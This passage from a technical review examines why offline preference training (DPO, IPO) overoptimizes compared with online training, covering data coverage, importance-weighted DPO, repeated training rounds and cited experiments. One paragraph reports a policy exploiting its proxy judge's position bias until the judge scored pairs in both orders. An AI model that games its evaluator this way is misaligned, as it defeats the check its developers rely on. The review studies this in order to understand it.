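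Higher-quality responses did not close the gap either. When the final online policy wrote both responses in every pair, offline training barely improved on the SFT model. In theory, IPO should have produced a better policy than the one that wrote the data, but the theorem assumes that the data can include every response. Training worked better when each pair combined an SFT response with one from the online policy at step 800 than when it combined responses from the online policy at steps 800 and 4,000. Closeness to the starting policy thus mattered more than how good the responses were or how much they differed. This would be expected if comparisons help most when they include responses that the policy currently writes.

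Better ranking doesn't explain the gap either. The proxy judges ranked pairs more accurately than the offline policies, but among the offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate. The online policies wrote the best responses, yet they ranked the original pairs correctly less than half the time. No policy ranked its own samples significantly better than chance.

Tang and colleagues then replaced IPO with a loss that only imitates the winning response and never pushes down the losing one's probability. Ordinary offline training still did worse than online training on two of three tasks, but training on the shuffled data now worked as well as online training. The order of the data may therefore matter mainly because of the downward push. When the order is random, a policy often has to suppress responses that it does not yet write or no longer writes, and the squeezing effect is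 strongest for such responses. However, the comparison covers only the range of KL that these runs reached, and a gap might have appeared at higher KL.

Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, also overoptimized. As size increased, the gap between shuffled and online data shrank on two of three tasks, while the gap between ordinary offline and online data shrank more slowly. If limited capacity were the main cause, increasing size should have helped more. But all the models came from the older T5 family, so the trend may not hold for current models.

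### When fresh responses make no difference

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when sampling from the current policy ("on-policy" sampling) is worth the effort. They varied how far the best responses were from the reference policy's typical responses.

In one language-model task, the true reward favoured the shortest responses, which the reference policy rarely gave. In another, it favoured responses near the average length in the data, about 203 tokens. The team trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and varied how many responses the policy generated in each batch. With larger batches, later updates used staler responses. Every update used the same number of responses, so any difference came from staleness.

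Training on fresher responses sped up progress and shortened outputs in the first task but made almost no difference in the second. In a third task, the team skewed the comparisons so that 95% of the responses were artificially short, unlike those of the reference policy, and fresher responses helped again. DPO followed the same pattern. An on-policy version, which used a learned reward model to rank several fresh responses, beat offline DPO when the best responses were far from the reference policy but only matched it when they were close.

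This supports the coverage explanation, which predicts no benefit when the reference policy already writes the best responses often. It is weaker evidence about overoptimization, because most of the experiments measured how quickly and how far policies improved, and a policy that reaches good responses sooner could still get worse later.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Fresh responses cost computation, and judging them costs more. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, instead keep the old pairs and make each one count as often as the current policy would produce it. They multiply the DPO loss on a pair by the weight

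w = [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] · [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)].

Suppose the reference policy produces each of two responses half the time, while the current policy produces them 80% and 20% of the time. A pair containing one of each gets a weight of 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. This is correct because the reference policy produces such a pair 50% of the time and the current policy only 32%.

With unlimited comparisons from the reference policy, the weighted loss equals the online DPO loss, provided the two policies can produce the same responses. With a finite dataset, the weighted loss can have high variance. The weights average 1 over the reference policy's pairs, but their squares average C², where C is the average ratio E_π[π/π_ref] from the discussion of coverage. Since C is at least e^KL, a policy only 5 nats from the reference has an average squared weight of at least e^10, or about 22,000. A handful of pairs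 would then dominate the gradient, which makes importance sampling unreliable when coverage is poor.

Nguyen and colleagues control the variance by capping the weights. (Their printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the cap, but the text makes clear they mean the smaller.) The best cap they tried was e, about 2.7. This cap limits how much weight a pair can gain, but the weight can still fall almost to zero. If training lowers each response's log-probability by 2, the weight drops to e^(−4), or about 0.018. Since both responses in a pair often lose probability, many pairs gradually stop having much effect on training. Nguyen and colleagues observed such a fall in the average ratio and compare its effect to early stopping.

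They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B on the TL;DR summaries, using a separate reward model as the source of true preferences. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of its regularized variants peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined as KL grew. Weighted DPO improved or held steady over two epochs at a much lower KL.

At a more typical β of 0.05, its advantage was modest. On a dialogue dataset, its win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, as judged by GPT-4, was 74.0%, compared with 71.1% for DPO and 67.2% for χPO. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored 6.3%, compared with 5.8% for DPO and 6.9% for χPO.

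Reweighting adds no information about responses outside the data, so better coverage cannot explain these gains. The gains suggest that part of the decline comes from continuing to train on pairs the policy is no longer likely to generate. Nguyen and colleagues did not include online DPO as a baseline, so it is unknown how much of its advantage reweighting recovers.

### Fresh responses need a judge

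An online run in Tang and colleagues' experiments used 4,000 batches of 32 pairs, or 128,000 new comparisons. Human raters would have had to label each batch before the next update. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a less demanding compromise, in which developers sample one batch of responses from the model before training and mix it with existing data. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) studies a range of options between offline and online DPO by varying how often the policy that generates the responses is updated to match the one being trained. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the two policies need not match at every step.

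Even so, most developers who train online use a model to judge the responses. This brings back the explicit evaluator that direct preference objectives had removed. Tajwar and colleagues point out that the rewards for these fresh responses still come from a model fitted to the old comparisons. Online training can spread that model's judgements, including its mistaken ones, to responses outside the data.

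The policy can also exploit the judge. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the proxy judge became less accurate as the online policy drifted from the judge's training data. They suggest this partly explains why online win rates fell. The judge also favoured one position in the pair, even though the team had randomized the order of responses in its training. Online training easily exploited this bias until the team had the judge score each pair in both orders and compared the results. A preference for length or a confident tone would be harder to remove, because swapping the responses does not cancel it.

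*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compares online and offline DPO on a model that predicts protein structures, using a reliable oracle to score each prediction. The TM-score measures quality and is 1 for a perfect match to the known structure. With 100 calls to the oracle, the two methods did about equally well. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average of 0.71, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. Extra labels helped only when they were on the improving model's outputs rather than the original model's. The comparison covers only one protein, over five random seeds.

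### Repeated rounds

Many developers train a policy, collect comparisons of its responses, and train again, sometimes with the latest policy as the new reference. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses IPO over many such rounds when the preferences are known exactly, so noise and missing data don't affect the results.

As a policy that generates its own training data improves, it writes fewer weak responses. IPO's next optimum can then become more one-sided, as in the earlier example with the weak response W. The paper proves that the optimum becomes more one-sided among the good responses when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and a few sufficiently distinct good responses clearly beat a long tail of poor ones.

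Two settings control the later rounds. The first, λ, is the share of sampled responses that come from the latest policy, with the rest coming from a fixed source. The second, α, measures how closely the reference follows the latest policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a reference that is always the latest policy.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer the first of two responses, β is 0.1, and the original reference gives both equal probability. Each round keeps a fraction α of the previous round's log-odds for the first response and adds 0.3/β = 3. With α = 0, the odds stay at about 20 to 1. With α = 0.5, they settle at about 400 to 1. With α = 1, they are about 20 to 1 after the first round, 400 to 1 after the second and 8,000 to 1 after the third, and they keep growing although the raters' preference has not changed.

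The paper proves a similar result for any number of responses with a consistent ranking, if the preference between two responses never weakens as their distance in the ranking grows. At α = 1, the policy collapses onto the top response. Below 1, it keeps some variety, but less as λ/(β(1 − α)) grows. In this idealized setting the top response really is the best, so the harm is a loss of diversity. With a flawed judge, the same process would concentrate the policy on whatever the judge overrates.

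Circular preferences lead to oscillation instead. Suppose there are three responses, each of which beats the next around the circle with probability ½ + a. Giving all three equal probability is a stable solution only if small departures from it die out, and the paper proves that they do not when

α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

When the preferred response wins 80% of comparisons, a is 0.3. At β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the second term is 3, so the policy oscillates even with a fixed reference. A policy that favours one response generates many copies of it. The response that beats it then wins most comparisons, and the next policy favours that response instead. If half the responses come from a fixed source, the second term falls to 0.75, and the oscillation dies out unless α is at least 0.5. Mixing old and new data or raising β therefore stabilizes training but slows adaptation.

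Simulations on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, showed both patterns across 4,924 sets of four responses with a consistent ranking and 118 with cycles. But the researchers chose a rating criterion, such as helpfulness, at random for each pair, which can itself create cycles. They also iterated the formula for 3,000 rounds without training a language model. Developers typically run only a few rounds, so collapse is the more pressing concern because it can begin within two or three.

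### Which explanations the tests favour

The tests favour explanations in which a fixed set of comparisons stops constraining the policy as it moves away from them. Data close to the starting policy helped most, fresh responses helped little when the policy did not need to move far, and giving less weight to pairs the policy had moved away from delayed the decline. Missing coverage, an unenforced KL penalty and the suppression of improbable responses could each produce this pattern. Song and colleagues found that enforcing the KL penalty on fresh samples helps even without new labels, but their result does not show how much more the labels would add.

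The decline can occur without mistaken labels. In the experiments of Tang and colleagues, the golden model always gave the same label to a given pair, without the random disagreement of human raters, and offline training still overoptimized. The decline can also occur without an infinite target margin, since they used IPO, whose target at their default β was 5. Chance errors and one-sided labels could still do harm where they occur, and no experiment here varied the label noise while holding the source of the responses fixed.

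Misspecification remains the hardest explanation to assess. The modest effect of model size is evidence against it, but fresh responses can improve both a misspecified policy and a poorly covered one, so the success of online training does not distinguish misspecification from poor coverage.
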